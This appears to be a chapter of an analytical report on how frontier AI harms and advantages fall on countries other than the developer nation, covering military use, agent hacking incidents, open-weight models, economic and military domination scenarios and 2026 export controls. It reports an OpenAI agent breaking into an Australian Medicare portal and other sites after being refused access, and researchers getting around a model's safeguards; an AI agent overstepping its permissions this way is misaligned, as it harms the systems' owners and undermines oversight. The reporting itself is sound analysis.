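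Outsiders would struggle to check such an estimate. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, reports that a US military spokesperson could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

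Anthropic refused to drop terms that ruled out the Pentagon's use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, CSIS reports. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. Neither term would have protected the school, because the first protects Americans and the second does not apply when officers approve each target, as the military says they do.

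### An agent acting without authorisation

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had refused the agent certain information, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November. It took three months for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office:

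| Delay | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Until OpenAI recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI told the Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

(OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August at the latest, so the first delay may have been shorter and the second longer. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States.)

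OpenAI sent its warning to an address for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026, also did not hear until 19 September.

The known damage is small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that there was no evidence it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government was alarmed by the behaviour of the agent and the company rather than by the damage. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a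 government website.

Before a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at the hearing. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed about it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that after OpenAI began monitoring its training models in real time, it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would support.

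Americans are exposed to such accidents too. OpenAI found the Australian breach during a review it began after its agents hacked Hugging Face, an American technology company. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. Without a breakdown of these incidents by country, we can't tell whether people in other countries have been in more danger per person than Americans.

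### Why some countries are more exposed

The agency that runs Medicare has security analysts on duty day and night, yet it did not notice an intruder in an old portal. A ministry with a handful of technicians would probably do worse. AI may also make weakly defended countries more attractive to criminals. Suppose stealing a small country's tax records takes $50,000 of skilled labour, and a criminal could sell them for $20,000. The theft would lose money, but if AI cut the cost of labour to $5,000, it would be profitable. Rich targets were already worth attacking, so cheaper attacks may change less for them. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, AI also helps attackers understand unusual systems quickly, so obscurity no longer protects those systems.

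Mistranslation is another cause of harm. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) cites the UN panel's finding that machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Safety tests of frontier models rarely reveal such errors because they seldom include the affected languages. Training data from too few countries causes similar problems. *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* (Homeland Security News Wire) gives the example of cancer detection software that misdiagnoses patients in the global South because it was trained on data from high-income countries.

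When a model makes mistakes in a neglected language, the people who speak it suffer most. This is less true of deliberate misuse, because attackers can choose which language to write in. If a model's safeguards failed in Hausa, a criminal could use Hausa to get help attacking a bank in Ohio. A government that cares only about its own people therefore has a reason to test misuse safeguards in every language, but much less reason to test medical advice in languages that few of its people speak.

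Few countries can examine foreign models for themselves. Orembo notes that government safety institutes get access to frontier models through voluntary arrangements with the companies, and that very few countries in the global South belong to the institutes' network. Kenya takes part, but she says it still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems. Other countries must rely on tests that someone else designed for different conditions. Australia found that having an institute does not guarantee timely information either.

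Countries outside the developer nation may also get defensive tools later. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers are also crucial for defence, and its staff used Claude to investigate the 2025 campaign. The Russian group used AI to keep ahead of security products, so defenders without similar help could fall behind. If price or restrictions on foreign access meant that American hospitals and banks got the best tools first, foreign targets would be easier to attack for a time, though how long is uncertain.

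These disadvantages can multiply each other. A medical chatbot might give 100 dangerous answers per million in English and 500 per million in another language. If doctors and pharmacists caught 90 per cent of the errors in the developer nation and 60 per cent abroad, 10 dangerous answers per million would reach patients at home and 200 abroad. If people abroad used the chatbot a fifth as often, each would face four times the danger faced by a person at home, instead of 20 times.

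### When the harm becomes catastrophic

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) distinguishes cross-border harms from AI partly by their size. At the small end is the case of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. At the large end are catastrophes whose consequences no single state could regulate, repair or compensate for. This threshold is useful, but it is high for small countries. A failure that Australia could repair in a week falls below it, yet might overwhelm a country with three large hospitals. It matters more to the victims whether their own government, with whatever foreign help it can get, can contain the damage.

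Most cyberattacks would stay well below either threshold. The deaths from an attack on hospitals depend on how many hospitals it disables, how long repairs take and how many extra people die each day at each hospital. If an attack disabled 1,000 hospitals for ten days and caused one extra death a day at each, 10,000 people would die. To kill a million, it might have to disable 5,000 hospitals for 100 days and cause two extra deaths a day at each. That could happen only if many hospitals depended on the same system and their countries had no quick way to replace it.

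Stolen records also usually do limited harm, even when hundreds of millions are taken. The victims may face fraud for years, but banks can block payments and governments can issue new documents. The harm would be much worse if a government used the records to find and persecute people.

A new pathogen can keep causing harm after the attacker has stopped, because each infection can cause others. Biological misuse is therefore one of the most direct ways for a single criminal to cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO. The attempts are concerning, though we can't tell from them whether anyone would have succeeded. Tran also gives the example of military or nuclear systems that use AI to start or escalate a conflict. A mistaken strike like the one in Minab could lead to a much larger disaster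 if the country it hit, or an ally, responded with nuclear weapons.

### The more ordinary harms in Africa

Orembo, of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, objects that global AI safety work concentrates on frontier models and misses the harms most common in Africa. She accepts that deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons deserve serious attention. But she says people's livelihoods are already threatened by more ordinary systems, such as credit scoring that excludes informal workers or automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause such harm, because the result also depends on the institutions that use it. In her view, measures such as transparency reports work only where courts, regulators and journalists can act on the information.

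One reply is that rare, large harms need separate treatment. Bengio and colleagues took this approach in the second edition of their survey, which they limited to risks at the frontier of AI. They thought high uncertainty there made rigorous analysis especially valuable. They left out topics such as bias and privacy, which the first edition had covered, and meant the second to complement broader assessments, including the UN panel's.

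People can also learn from ordinary harms in a way they cannot from rare disasters. If a welfare system wrongly cuts off 10,000 families a year, officials can count them, restore their payments and correct the rule. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100 million people also means 10,000 expected deaths a year. But in almost every year nobody would die, and people could learn from experience only after the epidemic had begun, too late to prevent it.

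This is a good reason to study rare disasters separately, but it doesn't settle how much money should go to each kind of harm or answer Orembo's point about missing evidence. Researchers who assumed that every country had reliable electricity and working hospitals would underestimate the damage from a rare disaster in Africa, too. Orembo's proposal for a regional safety institute under the African Union would help with both problems, since the same experts could test medical translations and check the safeguards of frontier models.

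In her examples, the developer nation also shares control with a local bank or ministry, which chooses the software and decides whether people can appeal. A selfish developer nation would ignore the harm to those people, but their own government could prevent some of it. That government has much less power over an agent that breaks in from another country.

### Openly released models

Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts because the public cannot download Claude. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. The company cannot see what those users do, and its home country's government cannot easily enforce its laws against someone running a copy abroad.

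People in other countries benefit from access to open AI models. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on one of the open Llama models from Meta, an American company. The firm could adapt the chatbot to local languages, and a local university could test the underlying model without asking Meta. A ministry could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems, and no foreign company could cut off its access. In his foreword to Bengio and colleagues' survey, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister of electronics and information technology, similarly calls the "responsible openness" of AI models essential for the global South.

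Whether an open model makes a country safer depends on how much it improves the country's defences. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to use a closed model against one country. If the company stops 80 per cent of them and local defenders stop 60 per cent of the rest, 80 succeed. If the model were open, the company would stop none, and local defenders would have to stop 92 per cent to keep the number at 80. A country with skilled engineers might manage that with the model's help, but one without them would gain less protection and still face nearly all the extra attacks.

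Companies may have less control over closed models than the example assumes. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a hacker who used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to attack European political parties and media for a month. If the company in the example stopped only 30 per cent of the attempts, 280 would succeed with the closed model. Local defenders would then only need to raise the share they stop from 60 to 72 per cent to do as well with an open model.

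For most crimes, a country could accept some extra attacks in return for access to an AI model, and improve its defences as it learned. It could not do this with a model that would help an amateur make a pandemic virus, because a single successful attack might cause a pandemic and nobody could withdraw the model once it was published. If an American company wanted to publish such a model, every country would be at risk, but only the American government could forbid the release.

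## Whether one nation could dominate others with an aligned AI

Aligning AI would make every country safer, because an AI that nobody controls endangers them all. But alignment only ensures that an AI obeys its controllers, whatever interests they serve. A government that wanted to extract mining rights or votes from weaker countries would find an obedient AI far more useful than an unreliable one. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) concludes that alignment is necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient, because the controllers must also share society's wider interests and answer to democratic institutions.

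Better alignment can make domination slightly more likely. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. If it stays under control, there is a 20 per cent chance that one nation uses it to dominate others, so the overall chance of domination is 18 per cent. Safety research that cut the chance of escape to 1 per cent would raise the chance of domination to 19.8 per cent. The research would still be well worth doing, but most of the remaining danger would be to nations other than the developer.

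The argument that one nation could dominate others with an aligned AI has four premises: one nation gets a large lead in AI, the lead gives it military or economic superiority, the superiority lasts, and the nation then uses it to control others. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of domination would be 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 6 per cent.

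Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A nation would need a much smaller lead to subordinate a small country. For example, a country of five million people with no nuclear weapons might be unable to refuse a demand from a nation that could never impose its will on Russia. Many of the objections below therefore apply more strongly to world domination than to the subordination of small countries.

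### How far ahead the leader is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many AI tests into a single capabilities index, finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. The table gives its estimates for Chinese models and for open-weight models, which anyone can download, along with Negele and colleagues' estimate for European companies.

| Models | Months behind the frontier | Period |
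|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | 2023 to about December 2025 |
| European | 6 to 12 | Late 2025 |
| Open-weight | 4 on average | Since January 2026 |

Other measures make the Chinese lag look smaller. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. This can be reconciled with a seven-month lag, which is also a small difference in score on Epoch's index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months of progress is about 8 points, or about 5 per cent of the just over 150 points that the best models scored in late 2025.

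The lag in months also depends on how we measure it, because companies release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese model released in December scores 148, and American models scored 146 in March and 150 in August. The lag is nine months measured from the March model and four months measured from the August one. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines. The method also affects the open-weight figure. Epoch AI puts that gap at 8 points, which at the usual rate would be nearly seven months of progress instead of four.

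The lead is short by any of these methods, but it would matter much more if AI made research faster. In terms of progress at today's speed, a seven-month lead is worth seven months now, more than two years if research goes four times as fast, and 58 years if it goes 100 times as fast. The advantage is smaller if the follower's research has also sped up.

So far, I see little sign of such an acceleration in Epoch's index, whose frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024. But this doesn't rule out an acceleration in research that the index measures poorly, or one that begins later.

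The United States has a larger lead in computing power than in models. It has about three-quarters of the total, while Negele and colleagues put Europe's share at 5 per cent. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that countries behind the United States and China may never catch up if progress keeps requiring huge amounts of computing power, energy and money, and AI can rapidly improve itself. A large American lead over most of the world is therefore easier to imagine than one over China.

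### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could dominate others through economic growth, without threats or fighting. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly all of the world's output. In recent history, economies have doubled in size roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same.

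AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output and pay for still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so a bigger economy would pull away from a smaller one. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.)

In his illustration, output after t years is:

Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

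Y₀ is initial output, and k is the strength of the feedback. An economy's growth rate is always k times its output. The table uses k = 0.01 and two economies with initial outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Bigger economy | Smaller economy | Bigger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2 | 98% |

The formula gives the bigger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe a period before growth reaches some limit. But less extreme growth would also produce a large gap. A country whose economy is 50 per cent bigger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3 per cent a year. If both then follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as big.

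The calculation treats each country as a separate economy, but trade changes the result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at the same time, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. A country can be confident of outgrowing the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that level, and uses Britain as his precedent. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. America's share is already 25 per cent, so it can't grow eightfold. Davidson instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight. That would take the ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, giving America about 70 per cent of world output. The same rise would take China from 1:4 to 8:4, or two-thirds of world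 output.

Britain's eightfold rise in its share of world output is a weak precedent. Davidson offers it as a comparison with the industrial revolution, but his figures begin in 1500, more than two centuries before that revolution began, and Britain still produced less than a tenth of world output at the end of the period. A small country can also multiply its share more easily than a large one because it needs a smaller part of the world's workers and materials. However, the United States would not need an eightfold rise to pass half of world output. It would have to triple its output relative to the rest of the world, and China would have to quadruple its own.

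A group of allies could achieve dominance sooner than a single nation. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output, and they could outgrow everyone else if they acted as one bloc. But this would leave the smaller members dependent on the United States, and relations among the allies may not be good enough for such a plan.

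No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive for the leading country too. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. A gradual separation would reduce output less, and he finds it more plausible.

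### How quickly other countries could copy

Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leading country had to discover. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century partly because they could adopt existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Other countries could also take apart a robot they had bought or train their models on the answers of an AI they had paid to use.

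American companies would have good reason to help other countries grow with AI. AI supplies mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. An American company could earn more by having its AI tell German workers how to build robots in German factories than by selling only at home. The robots would then be in Germany, where the government could tax them and engineers could study them. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to stop many such sales, even though they would make Americans richer.

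He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try it.

How fast other nations can copy the leader's technology depends on how good their own AI is. Suppose the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as it does today, and engineers elsewhere need a year to work out how a new robot functions and build their own. By the time they finish, the leader has made a century of progress at today's rate and the robot is obsolete. If those engineers have AI almost as good as the leader's, they can copy much faster. Open-weight models a few months behind the frontier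 would help them, but if AI were improving very quickly, those models could still be much weaker than the best ones.

A short lead also leaves little time to build factories. Davidson considers a company trying to own more productive capital, such as machinery and buildings, than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. He has since come to find faster doubling more plausible, because AI could improve a great deal through software alone before the race to build factories began.

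### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AGI fades and when it grows by itself. It tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it. In the model, these gaps determine the gap in income.

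In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful. Let a be the rate at which the follower closes the quality gap by copying, and b the rate at which it closes the gap in use. Let β be how much wider use improves the leader's AI, and ρ how much better AI increases its use. Once the initial head start has ended, the lead grows if:

βρ > ab

Suppose copying closes each gap by a fifth a year, so a and b are both 0.2 and ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are each 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is less than ab, so the lead fades. If they are each 0.3, βρ is 0.09, which is more than ab, so the lead grows even though the follower copies at the same rate.

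The model has three mechanisms that can make a lead permanent. First, in an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. This makes the parameter *a* negative, so even weak feedback between quality and use is enough to make the lead permanent. Second, in what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, companies learn from widespread use and improve their products. Third, the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use AI more widely and earn still more. A shortage of hardware can therefore protect the leader, since the follower has less money to overcome it.

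Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To do that, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. The two ends of each range are the results for economies where investment adjusts slowly and those where it adjusts quickly.

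| Length of head start | Lead fades | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% of runs | 39–46% of runs |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

In the remaining runs the lead grew slowly, and the leader's income was on average only 30 per cent higher after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected whether the lead faded. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that the runs that reached a 100-fold gap typically took about ten years to do so with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

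These shares should not be read as probabilities, because they depend on the inputs the model assumes. The model gives equal weight to every value from −0.30 to 0.50 for the feedback from AI quality to itself, so about 62 per cent of runs assume an intelligence explosion from the start. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs reached one, nearly all of them through investment in hardware.

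About 78 per cent of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of those without. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10 per cent chance would therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13 per cent of the time, rather than half the time. That figure also depends on other ranges that Sytsma had to guess, such as those for β and ρ, because no comparable technology exists.

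The model leaves out much of what might help a follower. It has no third countries, alliances, or trade in goods between the blocs. The follower doesn't copy any faster when it is far behind, even though there is then more to copy. Sytsma notes that if it did, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would stop growing, though possibly only after becoming very large. The main model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, which favours a bloc that has more AI. When he relaxes this assumption, a permanent lead is still possible, but its timing would probably change.

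The model assumes that nobody loses control of AI, so the income gaps it produces could occur even if alignment succeeds. However, Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can force others to obey. To turn an income gap into domination, the leader would have to take some further step, such as applying military pressure or controlling something other countries need.

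### Whether a short lead would win a war

Leopold Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be decisive in war, and that months might be enough. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compares such a lead to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated Iraq's army, then the world's fourth-largest. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

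Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, the same as the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. But a seven-month lead would equal only about six years. For it to equal 20, progress would have to be 34 times as fast as normal. His case for a lead of months therefore depends on a much faster acceleration, or on a few specific abilities, such as hacking good enough to disable an enemy's forces.

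Negele and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Critics of the comparison point out that Iraq also had poor training, command and morale, and was isolated internationally. New military technologies rarely shift the balance of power suddenly, though there have been exceptions, arguably including the tank, stealth aircraft and the machine that broke the Enigma code.

An army also needs time to build a new weapon in large numbers and learn to use it. If the follower is seven months behind and takes as long to build the weapon as the leader did, the leader alone has the weapon for seven months. It must either use the weapon in that time or find a way to stay ahead. The period would be longer if the leader could also build faster, which Aschenbrenner expects once robots run its factories. AI might also make an army stronger on the same budget by improving planning, training and supply.

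Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to complete domination. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and roughly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot give either country orders, because both could respond with a nuclear attack. Economic growth alone would not remove that threat.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let one nation disarm a nuclear-armed rival. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. This is possible in principle, but it would have to work almost perfectly the first time. If a rival had 500 warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 99 per cent of them, five would remain. The attacking nation could not test the whole plan beforehand, and its leaders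 would need to be very sure of it if they valued their own cities.

However, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Most others rely for protection on an ally's promise or on the restraint of the nation leading in AI. A nation that could not disarm Russia or China could still have overwhelming power over a hundred smaller countries.

A nation with an aligned AI might not need weapons to dominate others. Negele and colleagues describe a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which a maker can influence other countries' growth by deciding who gets its systems and on what terms. Segal notes that technology companies could also cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or regulation. Open-weight models weaken that threat, but a country would still need chips and electricity to run one, and the model would be some months behind the best.

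### Whether superiority would last

Past technological leads have eroded. *Decisive Economic Advantage* recounts how Britain once had a monopoly on industrial machinery and the United States once dominated semiconductors, but both lost ground as others learned to copy their technology. Britain tried to prevent this and failed. If AI follows the same pattern, the leader might have a few years of superiority, long enough to do harm but not to subordinate another nation permanently.

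Other countries could also try to slow the leader down. Sytsma tests two such policies in his model, both starting once the leader's income is five times the follower's. One restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and limits how fast it can expand its hardware. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, the strong form of this policy prevents the gap in 93 per cent of those without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. The other policy keeps the leader's products out of foreign markets, and prevents the gap in only 19 per cent of runs without an intelligence explosion and 1 per cent of those with one. Both policies generally work better if they start earlier.

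The countries best placed to try the first policy are those that make chips and the machines that print them. The leader would need TSMC and ASML as much as anyone, and either company could threaten to wait a few months and deal with a rival instead. That is a strong bargaining position if the rival is close behind. If it is years behind, the companies have nobody else to deal with, and the leader has time to hire their engineers or build its own factories. Negele and colleagues judge that even Europe's main levers provide only limited influence. (Rivals could also attempt sabotage, but that brings its own dangers for both sides.)

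A leading country could make a temporary advantage permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Davidson gives the example of space, where a country that collected the sun's energy would have far more than all the others together, because less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. If the leader produced 90 per cent of world output for a decade, then stopped growing because there was nothing left to invent, other countries would catch up unless it had claimed new resources. If it had claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, the others could learn everything it knew and still be much poorer. Davidson leaves open whether one country could claim more than its share of world output. The argument also requires technology that doesn't exist and assumes that other countries would let the leader take what it wants.

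### Whether the leader would use it

A nation that could dominate others with an aligned AI might not choose to. The United States did not try to conquer the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, despite calls for a preventive war. Davidson argues that many Americans would object to shutting democratic countries out of trade so that the United States could dominate them, especially since doing so would make Americans poorer in the short run.

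Still, a government can use its superiority without wanting to conquer anyone. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead and then enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear non-proliferation. He sees this as the best hope of avoiding disaster, and he may be right that some rules would protect everyone. But a country that cannot refuse those rules could not refuse worse ones from a later American government either. The good intentions of whoever first gains the advantage would therefore do little to protect other countries if the advantage lasted for decades.

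Governments already want to lead in AI. Negele and colleagues quote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which describes the United States as in a "race to achieve global dominance". By dominance, a government could mean only that its companies should sell the best products. American export controls on AI chips go further, since they deliberately limit what a rival can build. Neither the plan nor the controls prove that a government would demand obedience from other countries, but both make it harder to assume that a developer nation would ignore the political uses of its lead.

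The decision may also fall to very few people. Negele and colleagues discuss how company executives or senior officials could use loyal AI systems to seize power in their own country. An ordinary coup can fail because soldiers or officials refuse to take part, but plotters could replace them with AI systems that obey only the plotters. Once in power, the group could block foreign sales and direct the economy towards outgrowing other countries, with no voters or competing companies to stop it. Loyal AI systems would also help an elected government coerce a weaker country, because the government would need fewer of its own people to agree.

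## What subordination would cost other nations

A nation that leads in AI could gradually take away another country's independence while that country kept its elections and its seat at the UN. The table divides this loss into four degrees and gives a test for each that an outside observer could apply.

| Degree | What the country has lost | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign models | Control over services it needs | If the developer nation cut off access tomorrow, could the country replace it before people came to serious harm? |
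| Loss of bargaining power | The ability to get something in return | When the developer nation last worsened its terms, did the country win a change or compensation? |
| Coercion on particular matters | The ability to refuse some demands | Has the government adopted a policy it had publicly rejected, after the developer nation threatened a penalty? |
| Permanent rule without recourse | The ability to refuse any important demand or end the arrangement | Can anyone name a way out that the developer nation could not block? |

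Only permanent rule is full subordination, but milder degrees matter because they make permanent rule easier to establish. A government that can't replace a service it relies on has less bargaining power, and a government with none is easy to threaten.

The test for coercion will miss some cases, because a government that expects punishment may drop a policy before anyone makes a threat. To find these cases, an observer would have to look for plans that ministers quietly withdrew. Nobody can tell that a condition is permanent until much later, so the last test covers the ways out that exist now.

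A country risks subordination when it depends on another country that can do without it. Dependence alone does not make a country subordinate. The London policy institute Chatham House concludes that not even the United States and China can be fully self-sufficient in AI, because its supply chains cross too many borders. American companies need Dutch machines to get the best chips, but this does not make the United States subordinate to the Netherlands.

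### The restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut foreigners off from an American model within hours. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It had also released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, but only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

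The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both versions, whether they were abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The table is based on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls.

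| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | A set of American organisations |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | A set of American organisations, with talks continuing about other partners, including foreign ones |

The public had no access to Fable 5 for about 19 days. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) cites a report that the 26 June approval covered more than 100 American institutions, including large corporations and government agencies.

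The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same ones. Engadget also mentions a reported concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and work with it on future releases, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, but it made none of these promises to a foreign government.

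The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns that the order could reach software that sends requests to the model automatically. A foreign hospital might therefore lose a service without knowing which model ran it. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI that month to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners.

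The order did little damage by the test for dependence. Fable 5 was three days old, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, and they could go back to older models. Americans lost access too. The United States did not use the order to demand anything from another government, so this was not coercion. But the same order ten years from now would do far more damage to a country whose banks and clinics ran on a single American model.

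Britain's experience a few months later was closer to a test of bargaining power. Its AI Security Institute usually tests frontier models before release. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director told a parliamentary committee Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute their newest models until American officials had tested them. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

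The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Britain therefore still has some bargaining power, though these reports do not reveal whether it offered anything in return. It is also a close American ally with one of the world's most experienced testing institutes, so Kenya would probably have found it harder to get the decision reversed.

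### How a country can keep some bargaining power

Chatham House uses the term "middle powers" for countries that can't match the United States and China in AI but still want to influence it, and describes four strategies for them. A country can specialise in something the leaders need, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have done with chips. It can pool money and buying power with its neighbours, buy from several suppliers so that none is essential, or align itself with one superpower in return for access.

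Aligning with a superpower can benefit a country that has something to offer. The United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project, and got access to advanced models. But Chatham House warns that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change. It recommends "informed dependence", which means putting the terms in writing, keeping enough experts at home to judge foreign systems, and preserving the ability to leave the arrangement.

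Britain lost one source of bargaining power in 2014, when Google bought the London company DeepMind for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss, though many people at the time saw it as a vote of confidence in British AI. Few governments could have predicted how much the company would matter. Segal doubts that middle powers can control enough of the technology to become less dependent, and thinks developing countries have even less chance.

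### Rich people who cannot refuse

Subordination could leave people in other nations alive, healthy and much richer than they are now. Whether they would still have lost anything depends on what we think makes an outcome bad.

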